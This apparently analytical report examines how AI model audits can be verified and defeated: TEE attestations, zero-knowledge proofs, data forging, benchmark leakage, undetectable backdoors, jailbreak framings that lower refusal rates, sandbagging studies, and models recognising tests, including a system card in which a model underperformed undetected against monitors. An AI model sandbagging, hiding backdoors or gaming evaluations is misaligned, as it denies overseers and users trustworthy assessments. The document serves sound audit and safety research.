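For the audit, a fresh TEE starts and publishes a new key. The developer sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and questions. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, a restricted area that keeps malicious code in the model or the test from interfering with the rest of the program. The test code produces a single result, R, such as 1,970 refusals out of 2,000. The TEE publishes R with an attestation and shuts down.

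When the model is in use, another TEE fetches the earlier attestations, checks that it has loaded the right model, and attests to each answer the model gives. The user can keep these attestations as evidence. If a self-driving car crashed, for example, its operator could show a court which model had been driving and that an auditor had tested it.

| Protocol | What the attestation covers | What a reader can conclude |
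|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Digests of the full and the quantized model | The second came from the first |
| Audit | Digests of the tested model and of the test code and questions | This test ran on this model |
| Use | Digest of the model, the user's prompt, the answer and the audit result | This model gave this answer |

The second row omits the result, R, although Schnabl and colleagues write that the attestation binds the model and the test to it. In their pseudocode, the TEE signs only the two digests and publishes R separately. In a system built exactly this way, an attacker who could change the published result might replace 1,600 refusals with 1,970, and the attestation would still be valid. Developers could fix this by adding R to the signed data. The omission may be a slip, since the paper says its protocols leave out other details that a real system would need.

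Users also have to trust the test code. They can see its digest but not the code itself, which the auditor shares only with the regulator. A program that ignored the model and always printed "2,000 refusals" would still get a valid attestation. Because of the hardware, users don't have to trust the auditor about which model was tested, but they still need the regulator to have read and approved the test.

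### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, the TEEs in Amazon's cloud. They used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta the same size as Larch, quantized to 4 bits per weight. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: multiple-choice questions (MMLU), documents to summarise (XSum), and user messages that include attempts to provoke toxic answers (ToxicChat). They then repeated the tests outside the TEE, including on a graphics processor (GPU) with 16-bit weights.

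| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy | Toxic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No TEE, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No TEE, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| GPU, 16-bit weights | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The paper puts the prototype's cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU. This figure is too low because it is based on an ordinary processor without a TEE, which costs $2.61 against $0.12 for the GPU. With the TEE, the cost is about 48 times that of the GPU.

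Most of the slowdown comes from the lack of a GPU, and little of it from the isolation itself. With four cores, the TEE ran about 10% slower than the same set-up without it. It cost more than twice as much because Amazon's system reserves part of the machine for the host, so the researchers had to rent a larger one. Some newer GPUs can work with TEEs, but in 2025 the researchers noted that a protected model could not be spread over several of them, which would rule out the largest models.

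A developer that has spent millions on a model can easily afford to pay 48 times the usual price for a short test. If Larch answered all 2,000 requests with 100 tokens each, the audit would take about 30 hours at the prototype's speed and cost $11.60, compared with 17 minutes and 24 cents on a GPU.

The prototype is too slow for long tests. In AISI's test on the simulated company network, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security. The prototype would need about 460 days to produce that many tokens. Models read many of their tokens instead of writing them, and reading is quicker, but producing even a tenth of that number would take more than six weeks. Astra is also presumably far too large for the prototype.

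The same 4-bit model got 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6% on MMLU in the three set-ups without a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute such differences to randomness in how the model picks its words. With a pass mark of 50%, it would have passed twice and failed once. A developer who could repeat the audit in private would keep trying until the model passed. In this design the auditor has to send its test to a new TEE for every run, so it knows the number of runs and could include it in the certificate.

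### Auditing a compressed model in place of the full one

The preparation protocol also allows a developer to audit the quantized model and then deploy the full one, which is useful when the full model does not fit in the TEE that runs the audit. Schnabl and colleagues describe the audit of the quantized model as "a valid approximation" for the full one. But the attestation proves only how the quantized model was made. Experiments are needed to show whether the two models behave alike, and there is little experimental evidence.

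The two models produced similar amounts of toxic text: the 4-bit model in the TEE gave 12 toxic answers out of 500, and the 16-bit model on the GPU gave 13. With so few cases, though, chance could easily move either rate by more than a percentage point. If quantizing the model had raised its true rate from 2.4% to 3.5%, this test would probably have missed it. Two models with the same rate can also fail on different prompts, which would matter if one failed on the pharmacy's questions about doses.

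MMLU accuracy fell from 58.9% to 51.4%, partly because the two set-ups could handle different amounts of text at once. The researchers also compared 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit versions under the same conditions outside the TEE. The 4-bit version got 56.2% of its valid answers right and the 8-bit version 57.5%. This suggests moderate rounding does little harm to this model's general knowledge, but the comparison didn't include the full 16-bit version.

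These experiments also involve an honest developer. The preparation protocol does not stop a dishonest one from training the full model so that a dangerous behaviour disappears when the weights are rounded. The developer could then submit the harmless rounded version for audit and sell access to the harmful full one, with a genuine attestation linking the two.

It is safer for a certificate to cover only the version that was tested. The auditor could still report that M_q came from M, which may help someone investigating a fault. But if the host wants to run the full Larch, somebody should test that version.

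### Attacks on trusted hardware

Evidence from a TEE is only as reliable as the hardware, and researchers have repeatedly bypassed its protections. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks published between 2021 and 2025. In one, researchers learned secrets from patterns in the encrypted memory. Others disrupted the protected program with false signals or interfered with how the processor located its stored data.

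More attacks followed in 2025, named Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. They require physical access to the server, because the attacker must attach fairly cheap equipment to the connection between the processor and its memory. In some cases the researchers recovered keys that the hardware uses to sign attestations. With such a key, a developer could forge a validly signed attestation for an audit that never took place.

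Intel and AMD, which make the processors involved, replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. That is reasonable for a company that rents servers in a guarded data centre and mainly worries about hackers. It is a problem for Attestable Audits, whose stated aims include protection against people with physical access to the machine. The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro system, which these attacks did not target, but Amazon makes that hardware, owns the machines and employs the people who have physical access to them.

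The machine's location therefore matters a great deal. A developer that runs the TEE in its own building has a motive to cheat and plenty of time alone with the server. The evidence would be much stronger if a cloud company with no stake in the result ran the audit, or if the evaluator kept the machine, though the developer would then have to worry about the security of its weights.

When researchers discover a weakness, people who check attestations can stop accepting the affected versions of the software, because the register values identify those versions. This protects later audits but doesn't show which earlier attestations, if any, were false, so evaluators might have to repeat every audit run on the affected machines.

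Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several makers. If a reader requires an attestation from every TEE, an attacker would have to break all of them to forge the result. But each additional TEE holds another copy of the weights and the questions, and a thief needs to break only one to steal them. For an open-weight model such as Larch, only the questions would be at risk, because the weights are already public.

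### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware maker or the evaluator's account of the run. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model, com = Commit(h; ρ), where h is the model and ρ is a random number. The test set, S, is public. The developer then proves that it knows an h and a ρ that produce com, and that f(h, S) = 1, where f is a rule such as "the model refuses at least 98% of the requests in S". Luck and colleagues give a more general version, in which the developer also commits to its training data and the rule can depend on that data too.

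The proof system must meet three requirements: an honest developer can always convince the verifier, a developer whose model fails the rule has practically no chance of doing so, and the verifier learns nothing about h except that it passes. Luck and colleagues point out that the last requirement is unnecessary for an open model, so Larch's developer could use a proof without secrecy, which takes less computation. Such a proof might appeal to users who want to confirm a score but can't afford to run the whole test themselves.

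*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) gave the first general demonstration. A zkSNARK is a kind of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check. The paper's software translates a model into a circuit, which is a fixed list of arithmetic steps with a mathematical condition for each. It then creates one key for making proofs and another for checking them. The developer runs the test as usual and records the inputs and outputs. For each input, the software then proves that the committed model produces the recorded output.

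| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one output | Time to check it | Size of proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 390 MB |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1.1 million | 142 seconds | 0.42 seconds | 16 GB |
| Language model (nanoGPT) | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 219 GB |

The proving time depends on the number of arithmetic steps, which is why the language model took much longer than an image generator with four times as many parameters. Each output of a language model is a single token, so a proof of 2,000 answers of 100 tokens each would have taken more than 17 years on one such machine, even for a model with about one 32,000th of Larch's parameters. South and colleagues note that many machines could share the work, since the proofs can be generated after the model has written its answers. They still called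 their system "extremely slow" and unsuitable for the largest models.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) presented the first zkSNARK for a model on the scale of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left language models to future work.

Proving times have fallen a long way since then. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* gives a figure of hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. At 500 seconds each, proofs for Larch's 2,000 requests would take about twelve days on one machine if one proof covers a whole answer, and a patient developer could accept that. If each token needs its own proof, the same job would take more than three years.

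Besides speed, the developer has to consider how much the proof reveals. The simplest approach is to publish the proofs for all the answers in one bundle. Outsiders can then look for problems that the test's designers didn't consider, such as a face recognition system that works less well for some groups. But competitors can also use the answers to train a copy of the model. To avoid this, the developer can make another proof that reveals only the score. That takes more computing, and experts have to check the code that calculates the score and adapt it for each kind of test.

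Some scores are very hard to prove in this way. South and colleagues give the example of a programming test, where the proof would have to cover running every program the model wrote as well as writing it. Larch's test has a similar problem, because somebody has to decide whether each answer counts as a refusal. If a second AI model decides, the proof has to include that model too.

The developer can also still choose what to submit. If the test is public, the developer can try twenty snapshots in private and publish a proof for the one with the best score. The proof would be accurate, but Meta could have produced one for its experimental Llama 4 entry, so readers would still need to compare the commitment with the model in use. Translating the model into a circuit also involves some rounding, so the proof is about a slightly altered copy, and the doubts about quantized models apply here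 on a smaller scale.

A TEE is therefore the more practical choice at present for a developer with secret weights and a short, automatic test, provided a neutral party controls the machine. Neither method yet helps much with a test like AISI's, in which a model spends many hours attacking a network of Windows computers. A TEE large enough for the model could show which model chose the moves, but readers would still have to rely on AISI's account of what happened on the network, including the fault in its router.

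## When the developer knows the test in advance

The third premise is that passing the tests shows the model has the property in use. Suppose Larch's developer gets the evaluator's 2,000 dangerous requests before training ends. It could train Larch to refuse those requests and help with all others. The evaluator would load the right files and count the refusals correctly, and a TEE or a zero-knowledge proof would confirm the score. The certificate would be accurate but nearly useless to the pharmacy, because its customers won't send those same requests.

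Luck and colleagues studied this kind of cheating in schemes for certifying models, most of which use zero-knowledge proofs. The attacker is the developer, which can choose any training data and weights. The auditor follows the rules but can't see the data or the weights. Luck and colleagues call the method data forging.

### Why a valid proof is not enough

In the insurance example, h is the claims model and S is the audit set of n claims with their correct decisions. The observed error, ê(h), is the share of claims in S that h gets wrong. The model passes if ê(h) ≤ t, where t is a threshold such as 5%.

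The auditor wants to know the true error, e(h), which is the probability that h gets a new claim wrong when the claim comes from the same source as S. The proof establishes only that the committed model has ê(h) ≤ t on S. If the company chose h after seeing S, the observed error can be zero while the true error is almost anything. For example, h could store the correct decisions for the n claims in S and deny every other claim.

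The auditor might therefore ask for a second proof, showing that the company ran a standard training algorithm on a dataset it had committed to. This stops the company from writing such a list straight into the model. But the company still chooses the dataset, and it can build the data around the audit set so that ordinary training produces a model that decides the audited claims correctly and denies nearly all others. The company can then truthfully prove that it ran the standard algorithm, because neither proof covers how it composed the data.

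Privacy certificates have the same weakness, even without an audit set. Differentially private training adds random noise so that the model reveals very little about whether any one person's record was in the training data. The amount of noise depends on how much a single record can change the model. If a developer includes many copies of one person's record, the noise is too weak to hide that person, but a proof that the developer followed the training procedure is still valid.

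### What the attacks achieved

Luck and colleagues tried data forging on six public fairness datasets, covering subjects such as employment, credit and crime. The audit sets held 1,000 records each, or 500 for the smallest dataset. Most of the models were decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions about a record. In one attack, a tree scored over 99% on the audit set but under 30% on fresh records from the same source, well below the 50% expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no decision.

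A developer may want a model that is skewed in a particular way, not just inaccurate. The researchers used employment records as a stand-in for insurance claims and trained decision trees that denied claims at a normal rate during the audit and denied almost all of them afterwards. These trees were still right about 60% of the time on new records, because about 60% of the correct answers were denials. In another attack, the gap between the rates at which men and women got a favourable decision was close to 0 on the audit set and close to 1, the largest possible value, on new records.

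An auditor could try to catch the forgery by requiring proof that the training data resemble the audit data. The researchers tried two standard tests: Welch's t-test, which compares averages, and Levene's test, which compares how widely values spread. At the usual threshold, each test should raise a false alarm on about 5% of honest datasets. Neither test flagged any of the forged datasets. The forged data matched the audit data more closely than honest data did, because the developer had added extra copies of the audit records.

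Luck and colleagues prove that a broad class of similar tests would also fail. They doubt that other statistical tests would do better, but leave that question for future work. A search for repeated records might catch this version of the attack, since the disguise depends on copies.

These results come mainly from decision trees trained on tables of data. Such trees are easy to attack because the standard algorithm can keep adding questions until the tree reproduces every label in its training data, including the false ones. The researchers proved that the attack works on these trees but have only preliminary evidence for neural networks. In one experiment, networks trained on forged employment data averaged 88.8% on the audit set and 69.8% on other data. The gap is serious, but these networks would have failed an audit with a pass mark of 95%, and the researchers had chosen a design that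 encourages memorisation.

The developer may not need the whole test. Luck and colleagues report that their attacks work when the developer knows only a small fraction of the audit set. However, one setting in their experiments controlled both how much of the audit set the developer used and how many other training labels it falsified, so the results don't separate the two effects. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a study of security research with language models, offers more direct evidence. It describes adding between 20% and 100% of a test set to the training data of models that look for flaws in code, and reports that even a partial leak can raise scores significantly.

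### Six of nine published schemes

Luck and colleagues then examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three are vulnerable as designed. One lets the developer supply the audit data, another relies on the developer to commit to its real training data, and the third certifies private training. The other three leave it unclear when the developer sees the audit set, but their designers suggest using public datasets, which a developer could study in advance. The researchers stress that they have not broken the cryptography in any of these schemes, but the guarantees are narrower than users are likely to assume.

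One of the three schemes that resist the attack makes the developer commit to its model before the client reveals the test. Both sides also put down a deposit, and the developer loses its deposit if it can't prove the promised accuracy. The other two schemes keep checking after release. One proves a fairness result for each customer's decision, and the other has an auditor check customers' queries and the model's answers. So only one of the nine schemes resists data forging with a single check before release, as a model certificate would have to.

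### Fixing the model before drawing the test

The repair that Luck and colleagues propose follows a strict order:

1. The developer commits to the model and can no longer change it.
2. The auditor draws n fresh cases at random and sends them to the developer.
3. The developer proves in zero knowledge that the committed model meets the pass mark on those cases.

The developer may still have forged its training data, but it had to do so without knowing the cases. Because the draw is independent of the model, the observed error is now a fair estimate of the true error. A standard result in probability, Hoeffding's inequality, limits how far apart the two are likely to be:

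Pr(|ê(h) − e(h)| ≥ δ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nδ²)

Here δ is the margin of error. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.02, the exponent is −2 × 10,000 × 0.0004 = −8, and 2·exp(−8) is about 0.0007.

Suppose the auditor wants a model's true error to be at most 1%. A model that meets this target could do slightly worse on the sample through bad luck, so the auditor allows a margin of 2 percentage points and accepts an observed error of up to 3%. If a model passes, the auditor may conclude that its true error is at most 5%, the target plus two margins. A model with a true error above 5% has at most a 0.0007 chance of passing, and a model that meets the target has at most the same chance of failing.

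| Fresh cases (n) | Margin (δ) | Chance of a wrong verdict, at most | Accept observed error up to | Conclude true error is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 3% | 5% |
| 2,000 | 0.045 | 0.0006 | 5.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.0007 | 3% | 5% |
| 40,000 | 0.01 | 0.0007 | 2% | 3% |

Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. Larch's test had only 2,000 requests, so a margin of two percentage points would leave up to a 40% chance of a wrong verdict. With a margin of 4.5 points, Larch's 30 failures (1.5%) would support the claim that it fails on at most 6% of requests like those in the test. The bound is cautious, though. With 10,000 cases, for example, a model with a true error rate of 4% would almost always fail the 3% pass mark.

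The bound for the fairness gap depends on the size of the smaller group. An audit set of 10,000 people with only 500 women would be far too small to give any guarantee at a margin of 0.02.

The 0.0007 figure also applies to a single attempt. A developer that submitted 1,000 bad models, each to a fresh audit, could have up to about an even chance of getting one through. This is another reason for a certificate to include the number of attempts.

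Larch's weights will be public, so its developer could send the evaluator the digest before the evaluator chooses the questions, and the certificate could record both dates. This takes almost no work. For a secret model, the proof requires most of the computation, and proving 10,000 answers would take five times as long as proving Larch's 2,000.

The auditor also has to replace the test after each use, since the developer sees the cases in the second step. Luck and colleagues suggest gathering new data regularly, using further cryptography to hide the cases even during the audit, or auditing continuously on users' data, though continuous auditing would give up the single check.

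### Public tests and language models

Developers of language models, which Luck and colleagues did not test, often report scores on benchmarks that anyone can download. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes several ways for test questions to enter training data. A developer may collect them from the web with other text, pick them up from blog posts that discuss the answers, or add them deliberately to raise a score. Even accidental inclusion breaks the independence that the bound requires.

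*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for leaked test questions in four public base models, which have had only the first stage of training, on large amounts of text. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer.

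Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a misspelling in one of them. It also reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a science quiz. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. The lower score may understate ERNIE's ability, because it might have solved some of those questions anyway.

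The experiment shows that a language model can store a large part of a test set, so limited memory would not stop Larch's developer from teaching Larch 2,000 requests. The experiment does not show whether Baidu included the tests on purpose.

Models can also learn the rules used to grade them. One task in Terminal-Bench, a set of jobs for AI agents, asks for a harmony in the style of Bach but doesn't mention vocal ranges. When Qin and colleagues asked the model Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden grading program checks. An automatic judge found signs of such knowledge in 9 of 63 tasks while Kimi K3.1 Pro was working normally, and in 1 of 63 for the older Kimi K3.

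Leaked test questions can raise a model's scores substantially with little training. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a model trained on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six benchmarks. That model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, while the same starting model trained on 15,000 ordinary examples averaged 42.5%.

An evaluator can't count on detecting afterwards that a model was trained on the test questions. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies, which found that no detection method was consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access to the model and stages of training. An honest developer can't solve the problem by deleting exact copies of the questions, either. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that the training data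 may still contain paraphrases, parts of solutions and synthetic text derived from the questions.

### Evidence from safety tests

Most of this evidence concerns tests of ability rather than safety. The clearest case of overlap between a safety test and training data comes from *PsychoSafe* (2026), which presents a training set for teaching models to refuse in a psychologically informed way. Its developers found that 37 of the 440 basic prompts in SORRY-Bench, a public test of refusals, were also in their training data because both drew on the same public sources. They removed the 37 before testing, but a less careful team could easily have kept them and reported a better score without meaning to cheat.

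Even with those prompts left out, the trained model refused 17% of a separate set of 200 unsafe requests designed to contrast with harmless ones, compared with 59% for the original model. Training a model to do well on one kind of dangerous request can therefore make it worse on another, even when no test questions have leaked.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrail models, which decide whether to block a request to another model. The best overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public sources but 33.8% of 145 new ones. For one of IBM's Granite Guardian models, the gap was 6.5 percentage points.

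Young suspects contamination, but the two sets of prompts differ in other ways. The public set includes several hundred harmless conversations, while 135 of the 145 new prompts are harmful, and many of those disguise the request as research or business. The listed sources add up to 1,545 prompts, although the paper gives a total of 1,445. The study is good evidence that a high score on public prompts may not carry over to new ones, but much weaker evidence that leaked prompts are the reason.

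Tests of dangerous knowledge can leak too. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a check of common training datasets for questions from cybersecurity benchmarks. In data known to contain part of one benchmark, CTIBench, the check flagged 79% to 91% of that part. It may also raise false alarms, because texts about security tend to resemble each other. Such a leak would usually make a model look more dangerous than it is. A developer that wanted its model to look safe would instead train it to get the leaked questions wrong.

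Some safety scores change little when the questions are reworded. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models misuse what they remember about a user, compares results on 50 questions with results on reworded versions. On one kind of failure, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 36% to 34%, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 68% to 76%, a difference of four questions. Both models were already in use when the benchmark came out, so they were unlikely to have been trained on its wording. Similar scores on both versions are what a new test should produce, but they don't show that the benchmark will still work in two years.

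### Secret questions and new questions

An evaluator can keep its questions secret and reuse them. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists simple precautions for benchmark designers, such as not posting the questions as plain text and attaching a unique string of characters so that developers can filter the questions out of training data. A dishonest developer could instead use that string to find the test.

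A test also becomes less secret with use, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers can record the questions. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even questions with restricted access may reach training data indirectly, for instance when one model is trained on another's output. Luck and colleagues conclude that an audit is unlikely to be secure if the auditor reuses a test after the developer has learned much of it. Running the test inside a TEE would slow the leaking of questions to the developer.

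Users can't judge a secret test from a digest in the certificate, but the evaluator could publish the questions once it stops using them. Users could then check them against the digest to confirm that they were the questions asked.

Writing new questions for each audit avoids most leaks, but if an expert needed an hour to write and check each one, 10,000 questions would take about five years of full-time work. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that hard questions from specialists are less likely to leak than easy ones because they circulate less widely. But these questions also take the longest to write.

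Software can produce variations much more cheaply. *SDEval* (2025) does this for safety tests of models that handle images as well as text. Rewording 500 requests in 20 ways gives 10,000 prompts, but they are not independent, because a model that fails on one version will often fail on the others. Treating them as independent would make the bound far tighter than the test could support. If the rewriting software is public, the developer can also train on its output. The model may then do well on every new variation and still fail on requests that people write.

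### When users choose the questions

The bound assumes that the auditor can draw cases from the same source as later requests. An insurance company's claims may come close to meeting this assumption for a while. But attacks on Larch have no fixed source, because attackers choose their requests after release and change them when Larch refuses.

The way someone phrases a request can matter more than its content. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) gives refusal rates for several models on harmful prompts of different kinds:

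| Harmful prompts | Median refusal rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the study's main prompt collection | 94% | 62–98% |
| Reworded | 65% | 32–79% |
| Framed to persuade the model | 5% | 1–42% |
| Using known tricks to get round refusals | 24% | 8–83% |

An auditor who drew 10,000 prompts from the first group could correctly certify that the typical model refuses about 94% of them. With the persuasive framing, the same model would refuse only about 5% of requests. A mixture of all four groups would give a figure in between, but that figure would depend on proportions the auditor chose, which attackers don't have to follow. Even if the true failure rate were 1%, an attacker would have a good chance of succeeding within a hundred varied attempts, and anyone who found a request that worked could share it.

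The pharmacy could reasonably ask for a certificate in two parts. To cover ordinary customers, the evaluator could sample real questions, with their permission, and state an error rate with a margin. To cover attackers, it could list the methods it tried and how often each worked, without claiming a rate for methods nobody has invented yet. The first part would still assume that Larch answers an evaluator's question as it would answer a customer's.

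## When a model behaves differently under test

Suppose Larch's developer fixed the weights before the evaluator wrote any questions, so neither forged training data nor a leaked test could have helped. The third premise can still fail if Larch behaves differently with the evaluator than with the pharmacy's customers. Larch may contain a backdoor, which stays hidden until a particular input triggers it. It may sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than it could. Or it may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result.

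In all these cases the behaviour is part of the weights that the evaluator hashed, so the digest and signature remain valid. The developer may also be honest. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers could cause sandbagging by accident, for example through a shallow attempt to make a model forget dangerous knowledge.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

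*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes an imagined bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company builds in a mechanism that reverses a decision when an applicant makes a tiny change to the application, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested. It then sells the secret to applicants. The paper proves that in some settings the bank has no practical way to detect the mechanism.

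Honest training produces a classifier h, which answers +1 or −1. The dishonest company produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key. Anyone with the key can turn any input x into a nearby input x′ such that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). This backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish h̃ from h noticeably better than by guessing.

The guarantee depends on the detecting algorithm's access to the model. Black-box undetectability covers detectors that can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs, like an evaluator working through an API. White-box undetectability covers detectors that also have the weights and everything else about the model.

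The black-box result applies to any classifier. It assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Digital signatures need the same assumption. The company adds a component that checks the input for a valid signature and determines the output if there is one. Ordinary inputs have practically no chance of containing a valid signature, so nobody without the key can find an input on which the two models differ.

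The error bound for fresh test cases still holds for such a model. An auditor who drew 10,000 loan applications would estimate the error rate correctly, because applications that trigger the backdoor almost never occur by chance. The bank loses money because someone deliberately submits applications that do trigger it.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from people who inspect the weights. Larch's evaluator has the weights and might find such a check, though searching eight billion numbers could be difficult. An evaluator with only API access could not rule out this kind of backdoor, however many questions it asked.

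The white-box result is much stronger but covers only two kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer. One kind, trained by a method called Random Fourier Features, computes

h(x) = sgn( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

where sgn gives the sign of the sum. The training method draws the vectors gᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ. The dishonest company draws the gᵢ from a distribution that looks random but hides a secret direction. Adding the key to x then flips the sign of every cosine, which reverses the decision. To detect this, the bank would have to solve lattice problems, whose difficulty is the basis of much encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The result for the other kind of network relies on the difficulty of finding certain sparse patterns in noisy data.

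Neither white-box result covers a deep language model such as Larch, in which training adjusts every layer. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept, so it would be wrong to cite it as proof that nobody could find a backdoor in Larch's weights. However, nobody has a test that proves the weights contain no backdoor.

The result also weakens the case for certifying how a developer trained a model. The dishonest company can run the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers. A proof of correct training would not expose this unless it also covered where those numbers came from. The bank could supply them itself, or several servers could generate them jointly, in which case only one server would need to be honest.

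### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) look for ways to treat a model without first checking it for sabotage, much as people wash their hands without checking for germs. Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two answers. The program never receives x and y together, so sabotaging that particular sum would not help an attacker. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer.

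The method requires the correct answers to follow a suitable mathematical pattern. The paper proves that versions of the method work when the answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, and for a class that includes shallow decision trees. An attacker can't break this assumption, because it is about the correct answers, not the model. But nobody knows of such a pattern for deciding which requests a model should refuse.

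The treatment would also change what the evaluator certifies. Some versions process each input, so Larch's host would have to run them on every request. Another produces a clean model with new weights, which would need its own certificate.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) offers a more hopeful result for language models. It applies to attackers who plant a backdoor only by labelling some training examples as triggers, as in most published attacks on these models. If training can teach a model to recognise the triggers, a defender can run the same training on the same number of labelled examples and learn the same rule.

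Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, about the size of Larch. When the trigger rule was easy to learn, the attack worked and the defender could reconstruct the rule. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance. This doesn't contradict the 2022 theorem, because there the attacker tampers with the weights or the random numbers. The defender also needs many known triggers, and Larch's evaluator is unlikely to have any before someone has used the backdoor. The result therefore seems more useful for investigating an incident than for issuing a certificate.

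Further training may not erase a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a neural network into one that gives the same outputs, has one extra layer, and does not change under the standard training method. An evaluator would probably notice that training had no effect, but a backdoor could also survive in a less obvious way.

### Finding a model that holds back

Sandbagging matters most when a certificate reports that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If Larch scores poorly on questions about chemical weapons, the score is reassuring only if Larch answered as well as it could.

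Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether evaluators could detect sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability on a test. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two sandbagged on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms. A blue team of similar size had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how the red team had trained any of them.

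| Phase | What the blue team could do | Time allowed | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Read transcripts, vary the prompts, examine internal activity | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 |
| Two | Also train the models, using up to 16 correct answers | 80 person-hours | 2 of 5 |

In the first phase the blue team missed one sandbagger and accused all three honest models of sandbagging. The sandbaggers imitated a weaker model's answers so well that their transcripts looked normal. Probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger but also gave false alarms. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites later work in which probe results varied from model to model and generalised poorly across types of deception.

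Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the test restored the full performance of every sandbagger, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. An evaluator that only wants to know how dangerous Larch could be doesn't need that proof, and can fine-tune a copy of Larch, repeat the test and report the higher score.

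Taylor and colleagues warn that models with a password may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag on their own. They also used tests with clear right answers. Fine-tuning on other tasks did not unlock the models, so an evaluator would need at least one correct answer to the kind of dangerous question it was asking.

Fine-tuning also requires access that outside evaluators often lack. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that anyone with the weights can already use fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities. Larch's evaluator could do this, but an evaluator with an ordinary API could only vary the prompts and read the model's responses.

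Reading may not be enough for the newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes tests in which OpenAI told Astra to underperform without getting caught. Astra succeeded, even against monitors built to detect sandbagging. The tests show that Astra can hide deliberate underperformance, but not that it tends to do so without being told.

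### Models that recognise a test

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of ordinary conversations and coding work, then asked each model several questions about where each transcript came from. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each family of closed models, the newest scored highest.

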